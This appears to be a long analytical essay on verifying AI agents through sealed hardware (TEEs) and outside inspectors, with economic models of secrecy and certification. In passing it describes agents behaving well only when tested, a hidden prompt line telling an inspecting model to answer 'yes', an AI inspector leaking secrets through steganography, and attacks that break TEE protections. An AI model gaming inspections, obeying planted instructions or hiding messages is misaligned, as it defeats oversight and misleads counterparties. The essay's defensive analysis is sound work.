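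> **ω ≤ k × C × [1 − (1 − p)^(k^γ)] / (1 − p)^(k^γ)**

The paper's final formula is correct, but an earlier line gives the chance of detection as pᵏ, which would make larger conspiracies harder to detect.

In the paper's example, any three of five providers can rebuild the secret, *p* is 0.5% and γ is 2. The chance of detecting three colluders is 1 − 0.995⁹, or about 4.4%. Stephenson and colleagues base the penalty on the assumption that a detected breach destroys a provider's whole TEE business. They assume future sales of $15 billion a year across the industry, a 25% profit margin and a 10% discount rate, which makes the industry worth $37.5 billion, or $7.5 billion for each provider. The limit is about 13.8% of $7.5 billion, or just over $1 billion.

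They call these assumptions "somewhat ad hoc", and the answer moves a great deal with them:

| Change to the example | Most valuable secret protected |
|---|---|
| None | $1.04 billion |
| Breaches come to light independently (γ = 1) | $340 million |
| Two providers can rebuild the secret | $300 million |
| Base detection of 0.1% | $200 million |
| Penalty of $750 million | $104 million |
| One provider holds the whole secret | $38 million |
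| γ = 1, detection of 0.1% and penalty of $750 million together | $6.8 million |

The row with one provider is probably closest to a real inspection. Splitting a stored file among several firms is easy, but a language model has to work on the whole prompt at once. Cryptographic methods would let the providers run the model jointly on their separate shares, but *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) puts the overhead of these methods at 100 to 10,000 times and describes them as impractical for large models in interactive use.

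The formula also treats the thief as a firm with billions to lose, but a technician at the data centre has much less at stake. If being caught would cost the technician $1 million and the chance of detection is 10%, the limit is about $111,000.

The purchasing agent's ceiling is worth at most $2,900 to the supplier, far below any of these figures. But a provider that inspects many agents holds many secrets, so the relevant value is the total a thief could take in one breach. Ten thousand ceilings worth $2,900 each come to $29 million, not far short of the one-provider limit.

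### Why the power to forget is worth having

An investor in this arrangement sees the idea through its agent and forgets it if there is no sale. Schlegel and Sun study this ability to forget in isolation. They imagine a pill that erases chosen memories but leaves a reminder that the person took it, so that other people can rely on the memories being gone.

In one example, a US agent in Moscow wants to sell the KGB a list of names. The KGB won't pay for a list it can't check, and once it has checked the list it has no reason to pay. With the pill, the KGB pays first and holds the seller while it checks the names. If it doesn't want the list, its officers take the pill to forget the names, the seller returns the money, and they let the seller go. They gain nothing by pretending to dislike a good list, because they would have to forget it. Arrow's market then works, since the buyer can examine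 the information before finally deciding whether to buy it. The KGB can also make the seller take the pill, so that nobody else can buy the list.

The pill would have helped the two countries that went to war because the stronger one couldn't admit inspectors without revealing its weak point. Schlegel and Sun suggest that each side's general could visit the other's base, negotiate, and then forget what they saw.

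Forgetting can even benefit the person who forgets. In another example, a shopkeeper sells to the same customer on two days, knowing only that the customer values the product somewhere between 0 and 1. If the shopkeeper remembers the first day, a customer who buys then reveals a high valuation and faces a higher price on the second. Some customers therefore hold back, and the shopkeeper earns 0.45 on average. A shopkeeper who forgets charges 0.5 on both days and earns 0.5 on average, but the customer's average gain falls from 0.325 to 0.25. A supplier's forgetfulness therefore may not benefit the company buying from it.

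Unlike people, software can erase what it has learned, and a trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to prevent it from keeping a hidden copy. But a program that erases everything also loses track of how many times it has run. A company could restart the inspection until its agent passed, or a supplier could ask one question about the ceiling in each session. Forough and colleagues list this kind of reset among the practical weaknesses of TEEs. The two sides need a record outside the program that counts the sessions and doesn't reset with it.

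### Whether agents can tell that they are in a TEE

An inventor's agent has to believe that the TEE is real before it reveals anything. A language model's only evidence about the machine it runs on is its input. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, tested how ten models respond to different evidence. They took up the question after an earlier test with the board game Diplomacy, in which they expected model players that could negotiate in a TEE to form more alliances, but the players formed fewer and weaker ones.

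In the main experiment, each model acted for an inventor, and a buyer's agent asked for the technical details of the invention. The prompt had four versions. The first warned that there was no TEE and that messages might leak. The second claimed that there was a TEE. The other two made the same claim but also told the model to check an attestation, which passed in one version and failed in the other. Each of the ten models answered five times per version for each of ten inventions, for a total of 2,000 runs. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored how much of the invention each reply revealed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

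| Model | No TEE | TEE claimed | Attestation passes | Attestation fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| Grok 4 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| Grok 3 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
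| GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| **Average** | **0.30** | **0.45** | **0.47** | **0.09** |

All ten models revealed less when the attestation failed. When it succeeded, seven revealed more than they did with the bare claim, and three revealed less. Bottazzi and Park conclude that models can reliably detect danger but can't reliably verify safety.

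GPT-5.2 did worse than that conclusion suggests, revealing 44% of the details after the check had failed and 59% after a warning that there was no protection. At the other extreme, Claude Opus 4.6 withheld three quarters of the invention even after the check passed, which would prevent many of the sales that the NDAI model predicts.

The odd results for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash may have little to do with trust. When attestation succeeded, at least half of their replies revealed nothing. The models also had to use a tool in that version, so some may have handled the tool call badly. No model ran in a TEE, and the attestation was a few lines of text from the researchers. Newer models may respond differently.

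An owner can have ordinary software, rather than the model, check the manufacturer's signature and the measurement, and send the secret into the TEE only if both are correct. This is safer because a dishonest host could show a model text that looks like a successful attestation.

### From selling an invention to proving an agent trustworthy

Several of the assumptions behind the sale of an invention change when an owner only wants to prove that an agent is trustworthy:

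| | Selling an invention | Proving an agent trustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| What leaves the TEE after a success | The invention and the payment | The verdict |
| What a thief could gain | The value of the invention | The value of the agent's secrets |
| Whether the owner can submit something better than the real thing | No | Yes, a showpiece agent |
| What happens afterwards | The invention stays the same | The agent may change |
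| The effect of a mistake | A price that is too high, or no sale | Trust in a bad agent, or distrust of a good one |

Only the verdict leaves the TEE, so an owner can submit material that it would never sell. The value of the secret can therefore differ widely from the value of the deal. In the hardware deal the two are close, since the company's share is $3,000 and its ceiling is worth $2,900 to the supplier. But if the company had trained its own model, it would be putting weights worth perhaps millions into the TEE to win the same $3,000. The company should compare the value of its secrets with the security limit, and the value of the deal with the cost and risk of the inspection.

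To show that it isn't presenting one agent for inspection and using another, the company can also run its agent in a TEE during the negotiation. The TEE signs each message together with the agent's measurement, and the supplier checks that it matches the measurement in the verdict. This shows that the inspected code is the code in use, which a proof about committed code does not. If the company rents its model, the model's provider has to cooperate. The agent's memory also changes with every task, so the two sides have to agree how much change requires a new inspection.

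Running the agent in a TEE all the time also makes it harder for the agent to behave well only during tests, as some Volkswagen diesel cars did with software that detected emissions tests. An agent that entered a TEE only for inspections could recognise an inspection from the attestation. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, cite the Volkswagen case and add that the agent must also forget earlier tests.

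The company and the supplier could also let their agents settle the price inside the TEE, but the price would then reveal the company's ceiling to the supplier. If the supplier's lowest price is $14,000 and the program splits the gains evenly, a price of $17,000 means the ceiling was $20,000. The supplier could use that ceiling in next year's negotiation. Such a leak hardly matters in the sale of an invention, because a successful buyer gets the secret anyway.

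A language model that inspects an agent can also make mistakes, and the company can try to cause them. For example, the company could hide a line in the agent's prompt instructing any inspecting model to answer "yes". Nobody outside the hardware would see this, and the deletion would destroy the evidence. The two sides could instead keep an encrypted record that opens only with both their keys, so that they can investigate if the agent later breaks a commitment, but the record would also need protection.

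### What developers have built so far

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes most outside access to commercial models as *black-box*, meaning inspectors can only send requests and study the answers. *White-box* access, which includes the weights and the model's internal calculations, is still very limited. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that secure facilities could allow much deeper scrutiny with limited risk, but that existing arrangements fall short of what is possible.

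*Double Blind Evals* reports a pilot in which Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a commercial model with secret weights. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested it inside a TEE on Google's cloud, using unpublished questions from the safety benchmark AILuminate. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own private questions. An earlier trial in 2024 had used only GPT-2, an old public model, and five test questions.

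Both sides also had code they wanted to hide, yet each needed to know that the other's code wouldn't send its secrets out. Trask and colleagues suggest that each side show most of its code and black out the sensitive parts. The TEE then confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data anywhere. This wouldn't be enough for the purchasing agent. A hidden test could leak the ceiling through a legitimate "yes" or "no", so the inspecting program would still have to read the test.

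The pilot fell short of the design. Gemini uses proprietary code that Google couldn't easily remove, so AVERI couldn't inspect everything. Nobody outside Google could rebuild all the software and compare fingerprints, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. Trask and colleagues argue that a cloud provider would have to collude with the chip's manufacturer to break the protection. That is reassuring if neither has a stake in the result, but Google was both the cloud provider and the owner of the model under test. AVERI knew some code was hidden from it and accepted the arrangement. That may well be reasonable between partners, but a supplier dealing with a stranger should insist on a different host.

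The hardware slowed the calculations by less than 5%. Legal agreements and code review took much more effort, and a company would find it hard to justify them for one $20,000 purchase.

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, proposes a design for white-box inspection. Inspectors would use a standard interface to study signals from a model's internal calculations without seeing its weights, and a controlled exit would limit how much information could leave. This could reveal abilities that a model hides in ordinary tests. The hardware for this design is ready for use, according to the paper, but the interface still needs to be built and tested.

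Agents are harder to seal than models. Forough and colleagues cite measurements in which protecting the graphics chip reduced a model's speed by only 4 to 8%. But an agent also searches the web, uses other companies' software and stores memories, and much of this happens outside the TEE. Even when every message is encrypted, the host may be able to see which tools the agent uses, how often, and who it communicates with. An observer who saw a burst of traffic to a rival supplier could infer that the purchasing agent has another offer. Forough and colleagues found useful components but no established system that protects a whole agent.

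### How researchers have broken the seal

A TEE is meant to keep secrets even from the firm that runs the machine. Since 2025, researchers have shown several ways for that firm, or someone working there, to get past the protection.

Some attacks on sealed hardware need physical access. In October 2025, researchers disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device placed between a server's processor and its memory. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* reports that the device cost under $1,000 and could extract cryptographic keys from Intel's and AMD's latest trusted execution environments (TEEs). The attack also defeated the attestation of Nvidia's graphics chips, so someone could run an AI model with no protection and still appear to be protecting it.

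That device could only eavesdrop. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor et al., September 2026) presents one that interferes with the memory, built from $159 of parts. It makes the memory miss updates, so the processor goes on using old data. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the old data still decrypts correctly. The attack affects both Intel and AMD machines, and on Intel machines it lets the attacker forge an attestation. The attacker needs control of the server's software and brief physical access to the machine, once. A dishonest technician could manage this, as could someone who tampers with a server during delivery.

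The makers don't promise to stop such attacks. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) treats physical attacks of this type as out of scope. AMD took the same position and planned no fix, according to The Hacker News (2025), which also reported no evidence of anyone using TEE.fail outside the laboratory. Manufacturers can fairly limit what their products cover, but a supplier that sends its secret tests to someone else's building needs protection from the people in that building.

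The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes two other attacks, which let a dishonest host read data on AMD machines without physical access. Researchers used one of them to make a malicious program produce the attestation of a harmless one. AMD issued fixes, and some updates are due to reach server makers in November and December 2026. Anyone relying on an attestation should therefore also check that the machine has the latest fixes, and reject it if it doesn't.

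A host can also learn secrets without reading the memory. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) showed that on Intel machines, the pattern of memory use while a model prepares a prompt for processing can reveal the text. Intel does not claim that its TEE prevents this kind of leak. The researchers replaced the leaky step with one that hides the pattern and adds an acceptable delay. The leak matters particularly for the purchasing agent if its ceiling is in the prompt.

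Even if a TEE is sound, the user may be connected to a different machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that an attestation shows which software a machine is running but not which machine it is. Someone who has compromised one machine can divert a connection to it while the user checks the attestation of another. Researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this.

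Most of these attacks require control of the machine, so the choice of host matters. The supplier shouldn't be the host, because learning the ceiling on one deal could earn it $2,900, and the parts for DDRop cost only $159. The company shouldn't be the host either, because it could read the supplier's tests or forge a verdict. A cloud provider with no stake in the deal is a better choice.

With such a host, a TEE protects the ceiling well enough. Showing the supplier the whole prompt had an expected cost of $1,790. A 1% chance of the supplier extracting it from the TEE would lower that to about $18. For a laboratory with weights worth $1 billion, a 1% chance of losing them would mean an expected cost of $10 million per inspection. This may be one reason Google tested Gemini on its own cloud.

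## Work out whether an outside inspector is worth having

An owner who hires an outside inspector pays a fee and still has to show the secret to someone. Hiring one makes sense only if showing the inspector is much safer than showing the counterparties. It often is, because an inspector usually has less use for the secret and more to lose by misusing it. The owner also needs to show the agent only once, no matter how many counterparties rely on the verdict.

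### One inspector or fifty counterparties

Suppose an agent contains a secret worth $10 million, such as a model trained on years of private trading records, and 50 counterparties want proof that the agent is trustworthy. Suppose also that each has a 2% chance of misusing the secret, independently of the others, and that a single misuse destroys the secret's whole value. The chance that none of them misuses it is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. Showing the agent to all 50 therefore has an expected loss of about $6.4 million (64% of $10 million).

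Now assume that an inspector charges $200,000 and has a 1% chance of leaking the secret. The expected loss from a leak is $100,000, so the inspector costs $300,000 in total. If *V* is the value of the secret, *q* the chance that a counterparty misuses it, *n* the number of counterparties, *r* the chance that the inspector leaks it and *F* the fee, the inspector is cheaper when

> **F + rV < V × [1 − (1 − q)ⁿ]**

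| Counterparties | Showing the agent to each | Using the inspector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200,000 | $300,000 |
| 2 | $396,000 | $300,000 |
| 10 | $1.8 million | $300,000 |
| 50 | $6.4 million | $300,000 |

With one counterparty, the owner should disclose directly unless the secret is worth more than $20 million. Above that value, the inspector's lower risk saves more than the fee. If the secret is worth less than about $320,000, hiring an inspector isn't worth the fee even with 50 counterparties.

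The guess about the inspector's reliability matters most when there are few counterparties. With two, the inspector stops being worthwhile if its chance of leaking the secret rises above about 2%, but with 50 it would still be worthwhile at 60%. The assumption that counterparties leak independently matters more when there are many of them. If all 50 stored the secret with the same cloud provider, and the only danger was a 2% chance of a break-in there, showing it to 50 would be no riskier than showing it to one.

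The formula also assumes that the owner can lose the secret only once, which is true of appropriation but not of exploitation. A supplier that exploits the purchasing agent's ceiling takes $2,900 on its own deal without affecting the company's other deals, so losses from several suppliers add up. If the company sent its whole prompt to 50 suppliers for 50 similar deals, the expected loss would be about $88,000. If it moved the ceiling out of the prompt first, the expected loss would be about $920. An inspector charging $200,000 would cost more than the expected loss in either case.

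### Compare the inspector with doing nothing too

Banks solve a similar problem, as *Financial Intermediation as Delegated Monitoring* (Diamond, 1996) shows with an example. A business wants to borrow $1 million from 10,000 people who have $100 each. Checking on the business costs $200, so if every lender checked, they would spend $2 million monitoring a $1 million loan. If nobody checks, the lenders have to threaten to close the business whenever it pays too little, even if it has only had a bad year. This destroys $200,000 of value on average. A bank can check once, for $200, on behalf of all the lenders.

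Diamond calls the cost of checking *K*, the saving from it *S* and the number of lenders *m*. The lenders also need some way to make sure that the bank does its job, at a cost of *D*. Using the bank is worthwhile when

> **K + D ≤ min[S, m × K]**

The right-hand side is the cost of not checking at all or the cost of everyone checking separately, whichever is lower. The $6.4 million in the example above is only the cost of checking separately. An owner facing a loss that large would probably refuse to disclose, so the figure isn't a fair measure of what the inspector saves. Suppose being trusted is worth $20,000 per counterparty to the owner. With 50 counterparties, trust is worth $1 million, so an inspector who charges $300,000 is worth having. With ten, trust is worth only $200,000, and the owner would do better to stay silent or post a bond.

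Diamond's formula also includes what the counterparties save by not examining the agent themselves, which the first calculation left out. If each of the 50 counterparties would otherwise spend $10,000 on this, a single inspection saves them up to $500,000 in total, and they might reasonably pay part of the fee.

### What keeps an inspector silent

So far the 1% chance of a leak has been a guess. Whether an inspector would leak on purpose depends on its incentives. Let *g* be what it would gain by misusing the secret, *d* the chance that someone detects this, and *C* the penalty, including lost future business. An inspector that misuses the secret gains *g* with probability 1 − *d* and loses *C* with probability *d*. It does better by staying silent when (1 − *d*) × *g* is no more than *d* × *C*, which gives

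> **g ≤ dC / (1 − d)**

The limit that Stephenson and colleagues derived for sealed hardware takes the same form when there is only one provider. It assumes that an inspector who gets caught must give up the gain. If the inspector could keep it, the limit would be *d* × *C*, which is slightly stricter when detection is unlikely and much stricter when detection is likely.

| Chance of detection | Penalty needed for each $1 of gain |
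|---|---|
| 1% | $99 |
| 5% | $19 |
| 10% | $9 |
| 25% | $3 |
| 50% | $1 |

Suppose an inspection firm makes a profit of $10 million a year and would lose all its business if anyone caught it selling a secret. At a discount rate of 10%, that business is worth $100 million. If the chance of detection is 10%, the firm has no reason to sell a secret unless it could gain more than $11.1 million. If the chance is 1%, that threshold falls to about $1 million.

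The penalty needed to deter theft depends on what the inspector could gain, which is usually well below what the secret is worth to its owner. A firm that only inspects agents can't use a trading model itself. It would have to find a buyer, who would pay less for stolen goods and might report the offer. If the firm could get $2 million for a $10 million secret, an $18 million penalty would be enough to deter it, assuming a 10% chance of detection. A competitor that could gain the full $10 million would need to face a $90 million penalty. Owners should therefore avoid inspectors that sell agents themselves or advise the owner's rivals.

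An inspection firm that keeps copies is more dangerous. If it held 200 such secrets, it could sell them all for $400 million, four times the value of its future business. Somebody would almost certainly notice, but that wouldn't deter the firm's owners if they could move the money and close the firm first.

### Lessons from banks and other lenders

Leland and Pyle (1977), in *Informational Asymmetries, Financial Structure, and Financial Intermediation*, argued that transaction costs often look too small to fully explain why investors use intermediaries, and that information about borrowers may be a primary reason. If a firm researched borrowers and sold its findings, its customers could pass them on, as Arrow had pointed out. Customers also couldn't tell careful research from careless research, so they would pay a price that reflected the average quality. Careful researchers would lose money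 and leave, the average would fall, and eventually only poor research would be for sale.

Leland and Pyle's solution is for the firm to invest using its own research and sell customers a share of the returns, which nobody can copy. The organisers' willingness to invest their own money is evidence that the research is good.

An inspector could do something similar by guaranteeing the agents it approves. Suppose the supplier wants $2,000 if the purchasing agent breaks its promise, and an inspector offers to guarantee that payment for $50 a deal. On average, the inspector makes $30 a deal if the agent breaks 1% of its promises and loses $350 a deal if it breaks 20%. A supplier who knows the price of the guarantee can therefore tell roughly how reliable the inspector thinks the agent is. A bond from the owner reveals much less. The guarantee doesn't discourage leaks, though, so the inspector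 also needs a penalty for those.

*Proprietary Information, Financial Intermediation, and Research Incentives* (Bhattacharya and Chiesa, 1995) compares firms' willingness to pay for research under two lending arrangements. In one, each firm borrows from a single bank, which learns its technical secrets but doesn't reveal them to competitors. In the other, lenders may share what they learn among competing borrowers. A firm may invest less in research if its rivals will learn the results, so an owner choosing an inspector should ask which of its rivals use the same one.

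They also considered whether banks could help competing borrowers collude. An inspector that examined the purchasing agents of several rival companies would know the highest price each would pay, and could help them hold prices down together. None of the companies would object, so their contracts with the inspector wouldn't prevent this, and the suppliers or a competition authority would have to.

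Dang, Gorton and colleagues argue in *Banks as Secret Keepers* that banks have to be opaque for their short-term debt to work well as money, and that governments regulate and examine them because of this opacity. Regulators keep those examinations confidential too. Governments could supervise inspectors of AI agents in the same way. This would give another party access to secrets, but there would be far fewer inspectors to watch than agents.

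Officials also see confidential information in other industries. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) cites drug factories, tax records and competition cases, and points out that in each, the government has already decided what firms must do and therefore what it may look at. The paper finds no such settled basis for AI. Until there is one, most inspections of agents will depend on a contract and the owner's willingness to cooperate.

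### What a certifier chooses to reveal

An inspector that keeps secrets perfectly may still tell counterparties very little. *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) models a monopoly certifier that can discover a seller's quality and choose how much to reveal. In a range of markets, the certifier profits most by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard, and it can still capture a large share of the gains from trade.

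Suppose agents' reliability is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and suppliers will pay an amount equal to the reliability they expect. The certifier approves every agent except the worst and charges 0.5. Suppliers assume that an agent without a certificate must be the worst, so they pay nothing for it. Approved agents average 0.5, so suppliers pay 0.5 for each. The certifier's fee takes all of that from the owners, and the suppliers know no more than they did before.

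If trust is worth $1 million to the owner and a leak would cost $100,000 on average, a monopoly inspector could charge almost $900,000. The $200,000 fee in the first example therefore depends on some competition among inspectors.

Celik and Strausz (2026), in *Informative Certification*, separate what a seller already knows from what only a new test would reveal. In their main example, a product is either good or bad, and the seller knows only the probability that it is good. Better information creates value because buyers can then order the right quantity:

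| What buyers learn | Average gain from trade | Certifier's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| What the seller believes | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| The true quality | 1/2 | 0 |

The last profit is zero because, to sell a full test to every seller, the certifier has to set a price low enough to attract even those who are almost sure to fail. In this example, the certifier earns the most by revealing what sellers believe without testing anything. It offers the same empty certificate at many prices and lets buyers see which price each seller chose. A seller who thinks the product has a 50% chance of being good pays 0.25, and one who thinks it has an 80% chance pays 0.64.

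Celik and Strausz prove that a monopoly certifier can always maximize its profit with a scheme that reveals everything sellers know but gives at least some of them less than a full test. This is a problem for anyone who relies on an inspector to support a disposition claim. The owner of a purchasing agent often doesn't know how it will behave in an unfamiliar situation, so counterparties need new tests, which a monopoly certifier has reason to skimp on.

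A common proposal for keeping certifiers honest is to pay them a flat fee, whatever they conclude. Pollrich and Strausz (2023) show in *The irrelevance of fee structures for certification* that, in their model, a flat fee makes a monopoly certifier's certificates vaguer without reducing its profit. The certificates are vaguer because the certifier has to group bad products with good ones to make the fee worth paying for all of them. Counterparties who ask for a flat fee should therefore also specify which tests the inspector must run and how much detail it must report.

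One advantage of a vague verdict is that nobody would bribe an inspector to change a certificate that reveals nothing. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) makes this point about Lizzeri's model, but adds that buyers need information when quality depends on the seller's effort. An AI agent's quality depends on its owner's effort, because the owner decides how much to spend on testing and repairs. Albano and Lizzeri (2001), in *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, found that a certifier gives sellers more reason to supply good quality, though less than if buyers could see quality for themselves.

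An inspector may also have an innocent reason for giving a short verdict. *Coarse Grades* notes that certifiers such as Underwriters Laboratory, which award a pass or fail, typically keep the exact results confidential. An owner with a secret ceiling has good reason to want that confidentiality. But a supplier who sees only "pass" can't tell whether the inspector was protecting a secret or barely inspected the agent.

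### Which assumptions hold for agents

These models describe loans, used cars and consumer goods, so some of their assumptions fit agents badly:

| Assumption | Does it hold for agents? |
|---|---|
| The seller knows the quality | Partly. An owner knows its payment rules, but not how the agent will behave in every situation |
| Quality stays the same after certification | No. The owner can change the agent, and its memory changes with use |
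| Buyers find out if the certificate was false | Often for a broken promise, rarely for a leaked ceiling |
| A certifier can't start again under a new name | Usually true of an established firm, but not of an AI inspector |

The last of these could be a serious problem, since inspectors may themselves be AI agents. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) points out that reputation may not deter an agent that can cheaply take a new identity. In the earlier example, the whole $100 million penalty was lost future business. If an AI inspector could replace its identity and reputation for $10,000, the penalty would fall to that amount, and at 10% detection nobody should trust it with a secret it could gain more than about $1,100 from. An AI inspector therefore needs an identifiable company that is liable for what it does.

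Software does have some abilities that human inspectors lack. ARIA's *Scaling Trust*, a plan for a British government research programme, lists verifiable memory erasure as one. An inspector that has provably erased the secret can't sell it later. The plan also lists steganography, the hiding of a message inside something innocent. An AI inspector could use it to leak the ceiling through the wording of its report.

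### Why disposition claims favour an inspector

An inspector is most useful when nobody knows in advance which questions to ask, because it can explore before deciding what to test. For example, it might read the purchasing agent's logs and notice that the agent disputes deliveries mainly in weeks when hardware prices have fallen. No supplier would have thought to test for that. The inspector could then set up deals in which the price falls after the agent has promised to buy, and see whether the agent looks for an excuse to back out.

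Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of situation in which the agent might break its word, and it does so in five. An inspector that tests 50 at random has a 23% chance of finding at least one of the five. If the inspector can use the logs to narrow the search to 200 situations that include all five, testing 50 of those at random raises the chance to 77%. The gain depends on how much the inspector can learn from the logs, and there is much less to learn from when the agent has a short history.

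A language model in sealed hardware can do some of an inspector's work, but it can examine only what the owner gives it. A firm of inspectors can ask the bank whether the list of payments is complete, interview the engineers who wrote the harness, and come back a month later to see what has changed. It can also compare the agent with others it has inspected.

The disadvantage of an inspector who can look anywhere is that they see more secrets. An owner who needs to prove only that the agent can't spend more than $100,000 a day should offer a proof about the payment code rather than let anyone look through the logs.

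### Why anyone should believe the verdict

Anyone who hires an inspector has to decide whether to trust the inspector instead of the agent. Diamond notes that outsiders may be unable to verify that a monitor did any monitoring. *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (Strausz, 2004) describes two inspectors that failed in different ways. The accounting firm Andersen certified Enron's false accounts as accurate. In 2002 the German government had to recall the meat of 26,000 cattle after a laboratory carried out 40,000 tests for BSE (mad cow disease) unreliably, mainly to save money.

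In Strausz's model, a certifier can secretly sell a top rating to a bad producer. Buyers discover the lie once they use the product, and never trust the certifier again. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and testing costs nothing. The most profitable fee is 0.25, at which an honest certifier earns an average of 0.125 per period. A bad producer would pay up to 0.75 for a false top rating, six times that average profit. The certifier therefore stays honest only if its future business is worth at least six periods' profit. Raising the fee to 0.29 lowers that threshold to 5.8, so a certifier may have to charge more than the most profitable fee to stay honest.

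If two certifiers split the work equally, each would earn half as much but could still sell a false rating for 0.75. Each one's future business would therefore have to be worth 12 periods of its own profit instead of six. Strausz concludes that certification tends towards monopoly, which conflicts with Lizzeri's finding that competition can lead certifiers to reveal everything. As a compromise, inspectors could compete for a long contract that fixes the tests and the form of the verdict. The winner would then have valuable business to lose but couldn't decide to reveal less.

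A wrong verdict is harder to detect with agents than in Strausz's model. Suppose an inspector reports that an agent keeps 99% of its promises. One broken promise wouldn't show that the report was wrong, since an agent that good has an 87% chance of breaking at least one in 200 deals. Ten broken promises in 200 would be strong evidence, because the chance of that many would be less than one in 20,000 if the report were right. No single supplier is likely to have 200 deals with the same agent, so suppliers would need to pool their records.

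Hiring more inspectors helps only if they make different mistakes. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades an auditor's independence partly on who pays and controls it, and partly on whether it uses the same model family and tools as the agent it checks. Suppose one AI inspector misses a certain fault 20% of the time, and half of those misses come from a weakness shared by all inspectors built on the same model. The chance of missing the fault can't fall below 10%, however many of those inspectors the owner hires. Pairing the first inspector with one that also misses the fault 20% of the time, but has completely unrelated weaknesses, would lower the chance to 4%, though in practice no two models are entirely unrelated. The paper's protocol also requires a named human to sign the verdict, with the authority to withhold it.

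It also matters who hires the inspector. *Who Should Pay for Certification?* (Stahl and Strausz, 2010) concludes that the seller should pay, because this gives the best result for society as well as the highest profit for the certifier. Having the agent's owner pay also limits who sees the secret, because if every supplier hired its own inspector, the owner would again be showing it to 50 outsiders. But an owner that pays can shop around for a lenient inspector. Suppliers can limit this by agreeing on a short list of inspectors they will accept.

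### When the inspector becomes the target

The secrecy condition doesn't cover hacking, because an outside thief doesn't care whether the inspector loses its business. Inspectors are also more attractive targets than most counterparties because they hold more secrets. Suppose a break-in costs $5 million to attempt, succeeds 10% of the time, and yields secrets that sell for $2 million each. Attacking a counterparty that holds one secret brings in $200,000 on average, which is less than the attempt costs, while attacking an inspector that holds 200 brings in $40 million.

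An owner should therefore expect the risk of a leak to rise as an inspector gains clients, unless the inspector deletes what it no longer needs. If the same inspector held only four secrets at a time, an attack would bring in $800,000 on average, well below what the attack would cost.

Some secrets are worth more than an inspector stands to lose. Suppose a laboratory's weights are worth $1 billion and an inspector could sell them for $200 million. At 10% detection, the penalty would have to be $1.8 billion to deter the sale, but the firm in the earlier example has only $100 million at stake. Even at 50% detection, the penalty would have to be $200 million, twice what the firm could lose. An employee who could copy the weights has far less to lose than the firm, although the threat of prison may deter them more than a financial loss would.

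The laboratory can still use an inspector if it reduces what the inspector could take. For example, the inspector could run its tests on the laboratory's own computers, with no way to copy the weights. If a dishonest inspector could then sell only its notes, for perhaps $5 million, a penalty of $45 million would be enough to deter it, given a 10% chance of being caught. But the laboratory would control those computers, so counterparties would need some assurance that the laboratory hadn't interfered with the results.

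## Run the inspection so that the report does not leak the secret

An inspector who has no wish to sell a secret can still reveal it in the report. Suppose the company hires an inspector to check whether its purchasing agent keeps promises. The inspector poses as a supplier, offers the agent hardware at every price from $15,000 to $25,000 in steps of $500, and records whether the agent pays for what it agrees to buy. The report lists the results by price and shows that the agent kept every promise. But the list stops at $20,000 because the agent refused every higher offer, so any supplier who reads the report learns the agent's price ceiling.

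To avoid such accidents, the company, the inspector and the suppliers should agree, before the inspector sees anything, on what question the inspection will answer, what the inspector may access, what the report will contain, and who may *redact* it (remove passages before publication). Suppliers also need a way to tell that the agent they deal with is the one the inspector examined.

### Settle the question and the form of the answer

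For the hardware deal, the inspector should test whether the agent pays on the promised day in 300 test deals, and pass it only if it does so every time. This is a better question than whether the agent is trustworthy, which would leave the inspector to decide alone what to test and how much to publish. An agent that breaks 1% of its promises would have about a 5% chance of passing (0.99³⁰⁰). The inspector then publishes "pass" or "fail" with the date and the version of the agent, and keeps the prices in the inspection notes.

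A good inspector will also look beyond what was asked and may find other problems, such as a habit of disputing deliveries. The agreement should let the inspector report these, but not in free text, which can easily reveal secrets. For example, the report could have a second line stating whether the inspector found any other conduct that would cost a supplier money. The company would have a week to fix the problem before the inspector fills in that line.

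The inspector doesn't need the real ceiling. If the company has moved it into a separate program, the inspector can replace that program with its own and run the tests with invented ceilings, such as $12,000, $18,000 and $30,000. Even if the report carelessly listed the prices from the tests, they would reveal only an invented ceiling. The invented ceilings should cover a wide range, because an agent may be more willing to back out of deals close to its limit.

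The inspector can also use invented ceilings to check a draft for leaks. If the report on an agent with a $12,000 ceiling differs from the report on the same agent with a $30,000 ceiling, and chance doesn't explain the difference, readers can learn something about the ceiling from the report.

### Give the inspector only the access the question needs

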